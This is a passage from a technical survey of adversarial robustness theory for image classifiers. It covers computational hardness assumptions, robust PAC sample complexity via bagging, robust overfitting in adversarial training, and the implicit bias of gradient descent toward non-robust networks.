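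The Euclidean bound for halfspaces still holds almost unchanged. Its proof turns a formula with $n$ variables into a learning problem with a margin of about $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that took time $2^{(1/\gamma)^{2-c}}$ would solve 3-SAT in about $2^{n^{1-c/2}}$, which contradicts the randomized version of SH. The original theorem also allowed for a small loss in the exponent. If SH failed as well, a weaker bound could still hold. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) states a hardness result for a matching problem at three strengths, and the weakest version assumes only that some problems in NP take time $2^{n^c}$ for some $c>0$. The corresponding assumption for randomized algorithms would still rule out halfspace learners with running time $2^{(1/\gamma)^{c'}}$, for some smaller $c'>0$.

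The per-pixel bound does not carry over in this way. The usual proof that a labelling problem takes time $n^{\Omega(k)}$ splits the variables of a formula into $k$ blocks and lists all assignments to each block. For fixed $k$, writing this list takes longer than the time limit in SH. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes two possible substitutes: the assumption that FPT differs from W[1], and a new hypothesis by Stefan Szeider about finding a clique with one vertex from each row of a $k\times k$ grid. Szeider's hypothesis implies that finding a $k$-clique takes more than $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$ time, but the halfspace proof needs a problem that is hard even to approximate, and neither assumption directly provides one. The 2020 paper described per-pixel perturbations as provably harder than Euclidean ones, assuming Gap-ETH. The comparison no longer has that support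 and now rests on the running times of the best algorithms.

The sharper result of Blanc and colleagues still holds in a slightly weaker form. Their general theorem, combined with the randomized version of SH, implies that learners with up to about $n^{1-c}$ examples need time exponential in a power of $n$ close to 1. The earlier bound was fully exponential time for learners with up to $\delta n$ examples. Xiaoyu Li addressed such questions in *What does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mean for learning theory?* (2026). Brunner and colleagues recount that Li proposed the hypothesis that satisfiability takes randomized algorithms more than $2^{L/(\log L)^c}$ time, where $L$ is the formula's length. The new algorithms refute this hypothesis for $c<1/2$ and leave it open for larger $c$.

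Losing the lower bound does not give us a fast algorithm for learning halfspaces. The reductions show that a fast halfspace learner would solve 3-SAT, but using the new 3-SAT algorithms to learn halfspaces would require a reduction from halfspace learning to 3-SAT. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) makes the same point about $k$-clique, where the refutation has not yielded an $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$ algorithm. Some problems do benefit, such as finding a small set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph, but *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several that apparently do not, because their solutions must be connected. A natural way to express connectedness in 3-SAT uses on the order of $n\log n$ variables, which more than cancels the saving. A direct encoding of halfspace learning would likewise have to represent the arithmetic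 of $w\cdot x$ for every training example, which takes far more than $1/\gamma^2$ variables.

### The standing of each assumption

The table shows which assumption each result uses and where it stood in December 2026. None of the surviving assumptions has a proof.

| Result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean halfspaces: proper learning within a constant factor takes $2^{(1/\gamma)^{2-o(1)}}$ | Randomized ETH | False; the bound survives under randomized SH |
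| Per-pixel halfspaces: proper learning within a factor of 1.5 takes $d^{\Omega(1/\gamma^2)}$ | Randomized Gap-ETH | False; SH gives no direct replacement |
| Euclidean halfspaces: no proper learner matches $\mathrm{OPT}$ in $f(1/\gamma)\cdot\mathrm{poly}(d,1/\epsilon)$ | FPT ≠ W[1] | Unaffected |
| Euclidean halfspaces: no fully polynomial proper learner within a constant factor | NP ≠ RP | Unaffected |
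| Smallest perturbation of a ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Slow learning from about $\log n$ examples, by any learner | NP ≠ RP | Unaffected |
| Slow learning from $\delta n$ examples, by any learner | Randomized ETH | False; survives for about $n^{1-c}$ examples under randomized SH |
| Two classes in a hidden subspace | None, but covers only SQ algorithms | Unaffected |
| Label bit with a Blum–Blum–Shub string | Quadratic residuosity, which requires factoring to be hard | Unaffected by the refutation; fails against quantum computers |
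| Label bit with an error-correcting code | One-way functions | Unaffected |
| Parity checks without a label bit | Parity with noise | Unaffected |
| Noisy version of the hidden-direction problem | Lattice problems, as in learning with errors | Unaffected by the refutation |

The refutation of ETH does not affect the cryptographic assumptions, which are weaker. They require only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and the new running time is far above polynomial. Factoring and parity with noise already had subexponential algorithms before 2026. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm also solves factoring in polynomial time on a quantum computer, so the task that uses the Blum–Blum–Shub generator can be hard only for learners on ordinary computers.

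Learning with errors is the problem of solving linear equations modulo an integer when every equation is slightly wrong. Its hardness follows from the hardness of problems on general lattices. Many practical cryptosystems use lattices with extra algebraic structure, and an attack that exploits this structure would not by itself solve plain learning with errors.

The repaired task of Degwekar and colleagues relies on the safest assumption of the cryptographic tasks: that one-way functions exist, which is true if factoring, parity with noise or learning with errors is hard. A proof that P equals NP, with a practical algorithm, would remove all of these obstacles, because RERM could then run in polynomial time over any class of classifiers that have short descriptions and run quickly.

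## The sample cost of robustness over all distributions, 2019–2026

Even if RERM ran quickly, the classifier it returns might fail on new images. Of the guarantees described so far, the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues applies only to a restricted family of candidates or distributions, and the Gaussian analysis covers only one kind of data. From 2019 onwards, theorists studied how many examples robust learning needs when the data may come from any distribution. In 2026 they found that it needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

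### Learning without assumptions about the data

The standard framework for such guarantees is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner knows a class $\mathcal H$ of binary classifiers but not the distribution of the data. It succeeds with $n$ examples if, for every distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it returns a classifier whose error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the best classifier in $\mathcal H$. The best classifier makes no errors in the realizable case but may make some in the agnostic case.

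The robust version uses robust error instead and gives each input $x$ a perturbation set $\mathcal U(x)$, which the learner knows. The theorems allow any such sets, not only norm balls. Below, $\epsilon$ is the permitted excess error, not the attacker's radius, and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, not the number of pixels.

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) illustrates it with straight lines in the plane, where each side of the line gets one label. Lines can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle but never all 16 labellings of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. If the points form a quadrilateral, no line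 separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

The dual VC dimension $d^*$ swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers for which every combination of answers occurs at some point. For linear classifiers in the plane, $d^*$ is 2, because two crossing lines divide the plane into four regions, one for each combination of answers, while three lines make at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations.

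The two dimensions are often close, but the dual one can be exponentially larger. Suppose a class contains 2,047 classifiers and the domain has one point for each of the $2^{2047}$ ways they could label a point. The dual dimension is then 2,047, but the VC dimension is only 10, because labelling 11 points in every possible way takes $2^{11}=2{,}048$ classifiers, one more than the class contains. In general, $d^*$ is at most $2^{d+1}-1$.

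For ordinary learning, the number of examples needed is of order

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}\ \text{ (realizable)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ (agnostic)},$$

and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Simply choosing the classifier in $\mathcal H$ with the fewest training errors comes close to these rates. The dual dimension plays no role.

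### A class that defeats every proper learner

RERM, the robust counterpart of this method, has no such guarantee. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner can fail, no matter how many examples it sees, even though some classifier in the class is perfectly robust.

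The construction starts with $3m$ points, so far apart that the balls of allowed perturbations around them do not overlap. Every point has the label $+1$. For each choice of $m$ of these points, the class contains one classifier that outputs $+1$ everywhere except at one hidden spot in the ball around each chosen point. No two classifiers share a hidden spot. Each classifier is correct on all $3m$ original points, but an attacker can fool it on the $m$ chosen ones by moving them to the hidden spots.

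The VC dimension is 1 because at most one classifier answers $-1$ at any given place. Labeling two places in all four ways would require two classifiers that answer $-1$ at the same place.

Let the data consist of $2m$ of the points, chosen at random and equally likely to appear. One classifier has all its hidden spots in the other $m$ balls, so it is perfectly robust on these data. A learner given $m$ examples sees at most $m$ of the $2m$ points. Any classifier it returns from the class is vulnerable at $m$ points. The learner can choose one that is safe on the examples it has seen, but at least half of the remaining points belong to the data, and it cannot tell which. On average, the classifier is vulnerable at at least $m/2$ of the $2m$ data points, so its expected robust error is at least 1/4. The robust error therefore exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

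Combining infinitely many such groups, one for each $m$, gives a single class for which no number of examples is enough. This is consistent with the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues, whose sample bound depends on the number of candidate classifiers. One group has fewer than $2^{3m}$ classifiers, so the theorem implies that a number of examples proportional to $m$ is enough for it, but the combined class is infinite. The VC dimension does not reflect this difficulty because it measures how varied the classifiers' answers are, and the patterns of their robust mistakes are far more varied, with a VC dimension of at least $m$.

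A classifier that always predicts $+1$ is perfectly robust on all these data. It is not in the class, so only an improper learner can return it.

The perturbation sets in this example are ordinary balls, but the classifiers, with their isolated wrong answers, are artificial. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) studied an easier goal, in which the learner faces an attacker of radius $r$ but only has to match the best classifier's robust error at a slightly larger radius $(1+\gamma)r$. Even then, there are classes of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails. A simple method that does work is to run RERM at the larger radius and then give each input the majority label in a small ball around it, which removes isolated wrong answers. The number of examples this method needs grows linearly in $d$, but it also depends on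 the dimension of the data and on $\log(1/\gamma)$.

### The improper learner of 2019

For the original goal, Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds whenever $d$ is finite, whatever the perturbation sets. Their learner uses boosting, which trains classifiers one after another, each focused on the examples earlier ones got wrong, and combines them in a vote. It needs on the order of $d\,d^*/\epsilon$ examples in the realizable case, up to logarithmic factors.

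The factor $d^*$ comes from the proof, which bounds the number of training examples needed to reconstruct the final vote. A vote that is robust to every perturbation may need about $d^*$ classifiers, and reconstructing each one takes about $d$ examples. Because $d^*$ can be exponential in $d$, the bound can be too. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) still gave this bound, and Ashtiani and colleagues described it as the best known in February 2025.

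### A vote over resampled data

In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed the factor $d^*$ with a much simpler learner. It relies on bagging, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, in which many classifiers trained on random resamples of the data vote on each answer. Given $n$ examples, the learner repeats three steps:

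1. Pick a random number $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$, and keep the first $t$ examples.
2. Draw $t$ examples from these at random, allowing repeats.
3. Run RERM on the draw.

After on the order of $d^*+\ln(1/\delta)$ rounds, the algorithm returns the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. In the realizable case, the vote's robust error is at most of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

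The vote helps because a perturbation must fool at least half of the classifiers to fool the vote, and an attacker may need a different perturbation for each one. In the class that defeats proper learners, each hidden spot belongs to only one classifier, so an attack works only if RERM returns that classifier in at least half of the rounds.

Montasser's proof first fixes a rule $\phi$ that assigns one allowed perturbation $\phi(x)$ to every input $x$. Against an attacker who always follows this rule, robust learning becomes ordinary learning. The possible mistakes, $f(\phi(x))\ne y$, form a class of VC dimension at most $d$, and RERM makes none of them on its training examples. Existing theory then limits the share of RERM classifiers that can be wrong at $\phi(x)$ for a typical $x$. This limit holds for every fixed rule, including the one that picks the perturbation fooling the largest share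 of these classifiers.

The same argument fails for a single RERM classifier. The perturbation that fools it depends on which classifier RERM returned, so the attacker is not following a rule fixed in advance.

### Why the vote makes few mistakes

In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently obtained the same rate in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, using a different form of bagging and a proof by counting. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps or drops each training example by a coin toss. The exact version runs RERM on all $2^m$ subsets of the $m$ training examples and returns the majority vote.

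Suppose some classifier in $\mathcal H$ makes no robust mistakes on a sample. For each example in the sample, the vote is trained on the others and tested on that example under attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that the vote fails this test on at most $60d$ examples, however large the sample is.

Their proof first shows that many subsets give classifiers that make many mistakes. When the vote fails on a removed example, at least half of the subsets without that example give a classifier that is wrong at the fixed perturbation. Half of all subsets lack the example, so at least a quarter of all subsets give such a classifier. This holds for each of the $q$ failures, so, averaged over all subsets, a classifier is wrong on at least $q/4$ of the $q$ perturbations.

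Let $g$ be the share of subsets whose classifier is wrong on at least $q/5$ of them. These classifiers are wrong on at most $q$, and the others on fewer than $q/5$, so

$$\frac q4\ \le\ g\,q+(1-g)\,\frac q5 ,$$

which gives $g\ge 1/16$.

The rest of the proof shows that this cannot happen too often. A standard result, Sauer's lemma, limits how many different patterns of right and wrong answers a class of VC dimension $d$ can produce on $q$ points. For $q>d$ the limit is $(eq/d)^d$, far below the $2^q$ conceivable patterns when $q$ is large. At least one sixteenth of the subsets produce a pattern with $q/5$ or more mistakes, so some single pattern of this kind must come from a share of at least

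$$\frac{1}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

of all subsets.

However, RERM makes no robust mistakes on the examples it keeps. Any subset that produces this pattern must therefore leave out every example on which the pattern has a mistake. There are at least $q/5$ of these, and a random subset leaves them all out with a probability of at most $2^{-q/5}$. Combining the two limits gives

$$2^{q/5}\ \le\ 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

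At $q=60d$, the left side is $4{,}096^d$ and the right side is about $16\times163^d$. The left side is larger for $d=1$ (4,096 versus about 2,610), and the difference widens for larger $d$ or $q$. So $q$ must be below $60d$. For $d=10$, the inequality already fails at $q=350$.

For examples drawn at random, the average share of failures in this test equals the expected robust error of a vote trained on $m-1$ examples, so that error is at most $60d/m$. To get a high-probability guarantee, Hanneke and Shaeiri train such votes on initial segments of the data, with many different lengths, and take the majority of these votes.

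### When no classifier in the class is perfect

In the agnostic case, RERM may make mistakes even on examples it keeps, and a simple majority is no longer reliable. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead record what share of the classifiers vote for label 1 and use a separate third of the data to choose the share required for that answer. If $R^*$ is the lowest robust error in the class, the resulting classifier $\hat h$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

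$$R(\hat h)\ \le\ R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. With $R^*=0$ this gives the ordinary realizable rate, and in general it gives the ordinary agnostic rate. No learner can do better across all perturbation sets, because they include the trivial case in which the attacker can change nothing. Montasser's own agnostic bound has an additional factor of $\log^2 n$ under the square root.

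For $d=10$ and the largest possible dual dimension of 2,047, the old and new bounds compare as follows, leaving out constants, logarithms and the terms in $\delta$:

| Quantity | 2019 learner | 2026 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for an excess error of 10%, realizable | 204,700 | 100 |
| Examples for an excess error of 10%, agnostic | 2,047,000 | 1,000 |
| RERM runs on 1,000 examples, realizable | $10^{30}$ | 2,047 |

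The constants matter in practice. For $d=10$, guaranteeing an expected robust error of at most 10% requires about 6,000 examples under the bound of $60d/m$, compared with 100 if the bound were $d/m$. The sharper figure for $d=10$ lowers the requirement to about 3,500.

Binomial bagging also helps proper learners in some classes. Suppose that, for any collection of votes, the class contains a classifier that agrees with the majority wherever less than a fraction $1/k$ of the votes differ from it. A proper learner can then return that classifier, and Hanneke and Shaeiri show that it needs on the order of $(k\,d\log k+\ln(1/\delta))/\epsilon$ examples in the realizable case. The class on which proper learners fail evidently has no such finite $k$.

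### The number of RERM runs

Running RERM on all $2^m$ subsets is infeasible, but a random selection of subsets is enough. The selected classifiers must approximate the full vote at every possible input at once. This is the usual problem of estimating many averages from one sample, except that the learner samples classifiers instead of data points. The dual dimension therefore determines how many classifiers are needed, and on the order of $d^*+\ln(1/\delta)$ suffice to approximate one vote. The runs do not depend on one another, so they can be done in parallel, which boosting does not allow.

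For many natural classes this number is moderate. Montasser notes that the two dimensions are equal for halfspaces, and that for networks of threshold units the dual dimension is at most polynomial in $d$. In the worst case the dual dimension is exponential in $d$, and he proved that some classes require that many runs. For every $d$, there are classes with $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$ for which a learner that runs RERM at most $d^*-1$ times can have a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds for any number of training examples. In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three classifiers is enough for an optimal learner.

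With $d=10$, the construction works like this. In each part of the domain, every input has a default answer, and up to 1,023 of the classifiers give the opposite answer. Such an input exists for each default answer and each possible set of dissenters. Suppose that RERM has returned 2,046 classifiers, none of which is the perfectly robust one. Divide them into two groups, $A$ and $B$, of 1,023 each. Then there are two inputs on which they answer as follows:

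| | Input with default $+1$ | Input with default $-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Group $A$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| Group $B$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| Perfectly robust classifier | $+1$ | $-1$ |

The two inputs have different correct labels, but no combination of the returned classifiers can distinguish them. The class also shuffles the inputs at random within each part of the domain, so training examples from other parts do not help and the learner must guess. One more classifier would make one of the groups too large for the construction.

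The shuffling matters because the lower bound covers only learners that must explore the class by running RERM. A learner that already knew how the inputs were arranged could avoid the difficulty, so the theorem limits general-purpose methods but does not determine what a learner tailored to a particular class can do.

The vote gives an efficient learner in the realizable case if RERM is efficient and $d^*$ is moderate. Both conditions hold for halfspaces with a margin on every example. But even a single RERM run may be infeasible, as in the cryptographic tasks and for halfspaces with noisy labels. The 2026 results therefore remove an obstacle related to data but not the computational ones.

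For image networks, adversarial training only approximates RERM. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether combining adversarially trained networks in a similar way would improve their robustness on new images.

### Why the Gaussian gap remains

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning when the guarantee must hold for every distribution. In the Gaussian model, however, robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning.

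The 2026 theorem shows that the hardest distribution for robust learning requires about as many examples as the hardest distribution for ordinary learning. It does not compare the two tasks on the same distribution, as the Gaussian result does. The Gaussian model is easy for ordinary learning, and robust learning on it requires more examples, but still fewer than the worst case.

In the earlier example, which used images with 3,072 values, one sample gave an ordinary error of 1.5%, and about 16 brought the robust error below 1%. Linear classifiers on such images have a VC dimension of 3,072, so the worst-case rate for an error of 1% is about 307,000 examples, ignoring the constant. This rate applies to both ordinary and robust learning, because the best linear classifier in the example has a robust error below one in ten million, which makes the square-root term in the bound negligible. Both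 sample counts are far below 307,000, so the bound allows the sixteenfold gap between them.

Montasser and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that results for specific distributions follow different rules from worst-case guarantees. Photographs may well resemble the Gaussian model in this respect. Networks reach an ordinary accuracy above 95% on CIFAR-10 from 50,000 images. Their VC dimension is typically at least comparable to their number of weights, so for a network with ten million weights, the worst-case bound for an error of 10% would be at least 100 million examples. Ordinary learning on photographs is evidently much easier than the worst case, and the theorem places no useful limit on how many more photographs robustness requires.

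For some perturbation sets, robust learning can take fewer examples than ordinary learning. Ashtiani and colleagues give the extreme case in which the attacker may replace an input with any other. Only constant classifiers can then be robust, and choosing between two of them takes few examples, even if the class has infinite VC dimension. Finding a simple formula for the number of examples needed with given perturbation sets remains an open problem.

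### When the true label can change

All of these guarantees assume that an image keeps its label when the attacker changes it. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) dropped this assumption and used the alternative definition of robust error, based on the true label of the perturbed input. Under this definition, a learner has to know the true labelling rule even at inputs that rarely or never occur.

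Gourdeau and colleagues showed that no class of rules, except trivial ones, can be learned robustly from a polynomial number of examples over all distributions, even if the attacker may flip only one bit. A trivial class contains a single rule or two rules that are exact opposites. Their proof extends the following argument. Suppose that inputs are strings of bits in which the first two are always equal, and that the label is either the first bit or the second. No amount of data can show which, and without an attacker it makes no difference, because both rules give the same label. But if the attacker flips one of these bits, the two rules disagree, so every classifier is wrong under at least one of them.

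The problem also arises with simple distributions. A monotone conjunction is a rule that answers "true" when every bit in a certain set is 1. Such a rule is easy to learn when robustness is not required. The learner starts with all $n$ bits and removes any bit that is 0 in an example labelled "true". The number of examples needed is proportional to $n$.

Suppose the inputs are uniformly random, the attacker can flip up to 10 bits, and the true rule is one of two conjunctions on separate sets of 20 bits. A random input satisfies a given conjunction with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. In a sample of up to about 363,000 examples, there is therefore at least an even chance that neither conjunction is ever true, in which case every label is "false" under either rule. Yet in more than half of all inputs, at least 10 of the 20 bits in a given set are already 1, so the attacker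 can set the rest to 1. This makes that conjunction true and almost always leaves the other false. A learner cannot distinguish the two rules from such a sample, so its robust error will be at least about one quarter on average.

In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved that robustly learning monotone conjunctions takes at least $2^{\kappa\rho}$ examples when the attacker may flip $\rho$ bits. This holds for any constant $\kappa<2$, provided that the inputs are long enough and $\rho$ grows with their length. The bound also applies to every class that contains the monotone conjunctions, including halfspaces. According to Gourdeau, it remains exponential in $\rho$ even if the learner may ask for the true labels of inputs near its training examples. If the attacker can flip only about $\log n$ bits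 of an $n$-bit input, a polynomial number of examples is enough for monotone conjunctions and for the more general decision lists.

The need for exponentially many samples depends on how robustness is defined. If the classifier only had to give each perturbed input the label of the original input, always answering "false" would have an error of about one in a million in the 20-bit example. The counting proof for bagging also relies on a training example's label being correct throughout its perturbation set, which is not true under the definition used here.

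The appropriate definition depends on the data. Gourdeau notes that a few strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, whereas the classes in CIFAR-10 are generally well separated. The exponential lower bound therefore does not explain the low robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

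## Robust overfitting and networks that gradient descent misses, 2020–2026

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be low because adversarial training is a poor way to find robust networks. This explanation, the last on the 2018 list, is simpler than a lack of data or computing power. Since 2020, researchers have shown in experiments that adversarial training makes networks less robust if it runs for too long, and have proved that gradient descent can find a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

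### Training for too long

Ordinary image networks rarely suffer from long training. Their test performance usually keeps improving even after they fit every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust test error throughout. The size of the training steps dropped at epochs 100 and 150, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. Shortly after the first drop, robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. They called this robust overfitting, and it also occurred on other datasets:

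| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The obvious remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the point where it was most robust. This changed how much progress later methods seemed to have made. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4%, eight points below that of plain adversarial training run to the end. But the TRADES figure came from an early point in training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, had an error of 42.3% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper. Early stopping therefore recovers the whole of the apparent eight-point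 gain, and Rice and colleagues reached the same conclusion about virtually all the recent improvements. (Attacks of this kind overstate robust accuracy, so the one-point lead over TRADES means little.)

Using test images to choose when to stop training would make the robust error look too low. Rice and colleagues therefore also withheld 1,000 training images from a smaller network and used them to decide when to stop. The network's robust test error was 46.9% at that point, compared with a low of 46.7% during training.

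Other standard remedies for overfitting did less. The smaller network ended training with a robust error between 48.8% and 55.2% when large weights were penalized or when training images were partly masked or blended together. Smoother step-size schedules only smoothed the error curve, and they raised its minimum. Wider networks had lower robust error both at their best and at the end of training, but the gap between those two errors remained. Only combining early stopping with the 500,000 unlabelled images of Carmon and colleagues improved significantly on early stopping alone, lowering the error to 40.2%.

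On CIFAR-10, about eight points of robust error were due to the training method, since stopping at the best time removed them. The other 43 points remained.

### A small example of a missed robust network

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit them in many ways, and the training algorithm determines which one it ends up with. This tendency is called implicit bias. For ordinary training, theorists can describe it precisely in the case of two-layer ReLU networks,

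$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Suppose that gradient descent with very small steps minimizes a standard loss and reaches a point where it classifies all the training data correctly. According to a theorem that Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, build on, the direction of the parameter vector $\theta$ then approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for

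$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example.}$$

Training favours small parameters that still give every example a score of at least 1. For a linear classifier without a bias term, this maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, which makes the classifier as robust as possible to Euclidean perturbations of the training points. In a two-layer network, keeping the parameters small can conflict with robustness.

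Vardi and colleagues give a simple example. Each of $d$ training points has a single nonzero coordinate, of size $\sqrt d$, and no two points share it. Half of the points have the label $+1$ and half have $-1$. Two networks, each with one unit per point and $v_j=y_j$, fit these data perfectly. For $d=3{,}072$ they compare as follows:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $w_j$ | $2x_j/d$ | $x_j/d$ |
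| Bias $b_j$ | $-1$ | $0$ |
| Output at $x_i$ | $y_i$ | $y_i$ |
| Sum of squared parameters | 6,148 | 3,073 |
| Robustness in the $\ell_2$ norm | Withstands any change shorter than 27.7 | A change of length 2.8 reverses the output |

In the first network, only one unit is active at each training point. The others receive an input of $-1$, and an attacker has to move the point by at least $\sqrt d/2$, or 27.7, to activate any of them. In the second network, the other units receive exactly 0, so even a tiny change to the point can activate them. To attack a positive point, the attacker adds $4/d$ times each negative point. Each of the 1,536 negative units then outputs $4/d$, and together they lower the score from $+1$ to $-1$. Training favours smaller parameters, and by that criterion the second network is the better of the two.

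### The general theorems

Vardi and colleagues proved a similar result for any nearly perpendicular training points of length $\sqrt d$. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended it to clustered data, which let them also make a claim about new examples. Both results require each label to cover a fixed share of the points or clusters.

| | Vardi and colleagues | Frei and colleagues |
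|---|---|---|
| Data | $m$ nearly perpendicular points of length $\sqrt d$ | $k$ Gaussian clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular and have length $\sqrt d$ |
| $\ell_2$ perturbation that some network withstands | Of order $\sqrt d$ | $\sqrt d/8$ |
| $\ell_2$ perturbation that fools the trained network | Of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ | Of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ |
| Points on which the attack works | Every training point | Nearly all new points |

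With about $\sqrt d$ clusters (up to logarithmic factors), a perturbation of order $d^{1/4}$ makes the trained network fail, although a robust network would withstand one of order $\sqrt d$. The trained network is still accurate on unperturbed data if the training set has at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, which is enough to include every cluster.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by $d$. Its score on a typical example is of order 1, and its weight vector has length about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ along that vector is enough to change the score's sign. The classifier responds to all $k$ cluster directions, which lets an attacker combine small changes along each of them, while the robust network responds only to the direction of the nearest cluster. Frei and colleagues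 proved that the trained ReLU network, though nonlinear, shares the linear classifier's weakness.

The same perturbation, up to its sign, works on nearly every example and against every two-layer network that training could converge to. Real adversarial examples often transfer in the same way. The result holds for any width, so adding units does not help. In experiments by Vardi and colleagues on random points, the perturbation needed was almost the same size at widths from 100 to 8,000. The attack also worked with far more training points than their theorem allows.

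Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same examples is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The data are therefore sufficient to learn a robust classifier, and computing one is easy, but gradient descent fails to find one.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to photographs, which are far from perpendicular to one another. For inputs of CIFAR-10's size, the theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers at most 1,024 training points, even if they are exactly perpendicular. For inputs of the same size, the assumptions of Frei and colleagues allow only nine clusters in one of their examples, which has perpendicular centres and noise of size $1/\sqrt d$ per coordinate. The theorems are about shallow networks and describe their behaviour as the input dimension $d$ grows.

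These results also concern ordinary training, which unsurprisingly leaves networks fragile because its objective does not account for an attacker. In the small example, an attacker with a radius of 3 fools the second network on every training point, so adversarial training at that radius could not reach a low loss with that network. The open question for CIFAR-10 is why adversarial training succeeds on the training images but fails on new ones.

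### What adversarial training memorizes

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent attempts to explain this from the dynamics of training or the complexity of what a network must represent. One of the most detailed is *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), which analyses how a two-layer network learns features under adversarial training.

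In their model, an image consists of patches. One patch contains a signal that gives the label, and the rest contain noise. Most images carry a signal that the network can represent. A few carry a different signal, to which the network is blind by construction. Training then goes through two stages:

1. The network learns the signal it can represent. Its loss on most images becomes small, and they stop influencing the weights.
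2. The few remaining images still have a high loss. The network cannot use their signal, so it memorizes the noise in at least one of them.

If every image is learnable, the second stage never happens and robust test error tends to zero. With even a few unlearnable images, robust test error is at least one half, minus a vanishing term, even on new images whose signal the network has learned. The attacker can add the memorized noise pattern to a new image and outweigh the signal. The theory also explains why early stopping helps, since the network learns the signal before it memorizes the noise.

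The theorem assumes that the attacker can alter only the signal patch during training but the entire input at test time. This makes the failure more likely because the network never trains against the attack that defeats it. Adversarial training on the entire input would at least discourage such memorization, but the theorem does not show whether that would be enough.

The experiments on real images do not depend on this assumption. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each of several architectures, using six training methods, and looked for CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong under attack when each network was at its most robust. They found 5,217 such images for ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, and 1,559 for a much larger one. Robust overfitting in ResNet-18 became worse when they replaced learnable images with these unlearnable images, which made up as much as 20% of the training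 set. Network size is therefore part of the cause, since a larger network can learn images that a smaller one can only memorize.

But the procedure matters too. In adversarial distillation, a network learns from the predicted probabilities of an already robust "teacher" instead of from fixed labels. Lee and Chung compared two teachers, one confident about the unlearnable images and the other uncertain, across five distillation methods:

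| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in robust test accuracy from its peak | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Final robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Final robust generalisation gap | 53 points | 28 points |

With an uncertain teacher, training does little to force the network to fit images it cannot learn. The choice of teacher raised robust accuracy by ten points and almost eliminated the late decline. But a 28-point gap between training and test images remained, so robust overfitting explains only part of the failure to generalize.

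### Voting among adversarially trained models

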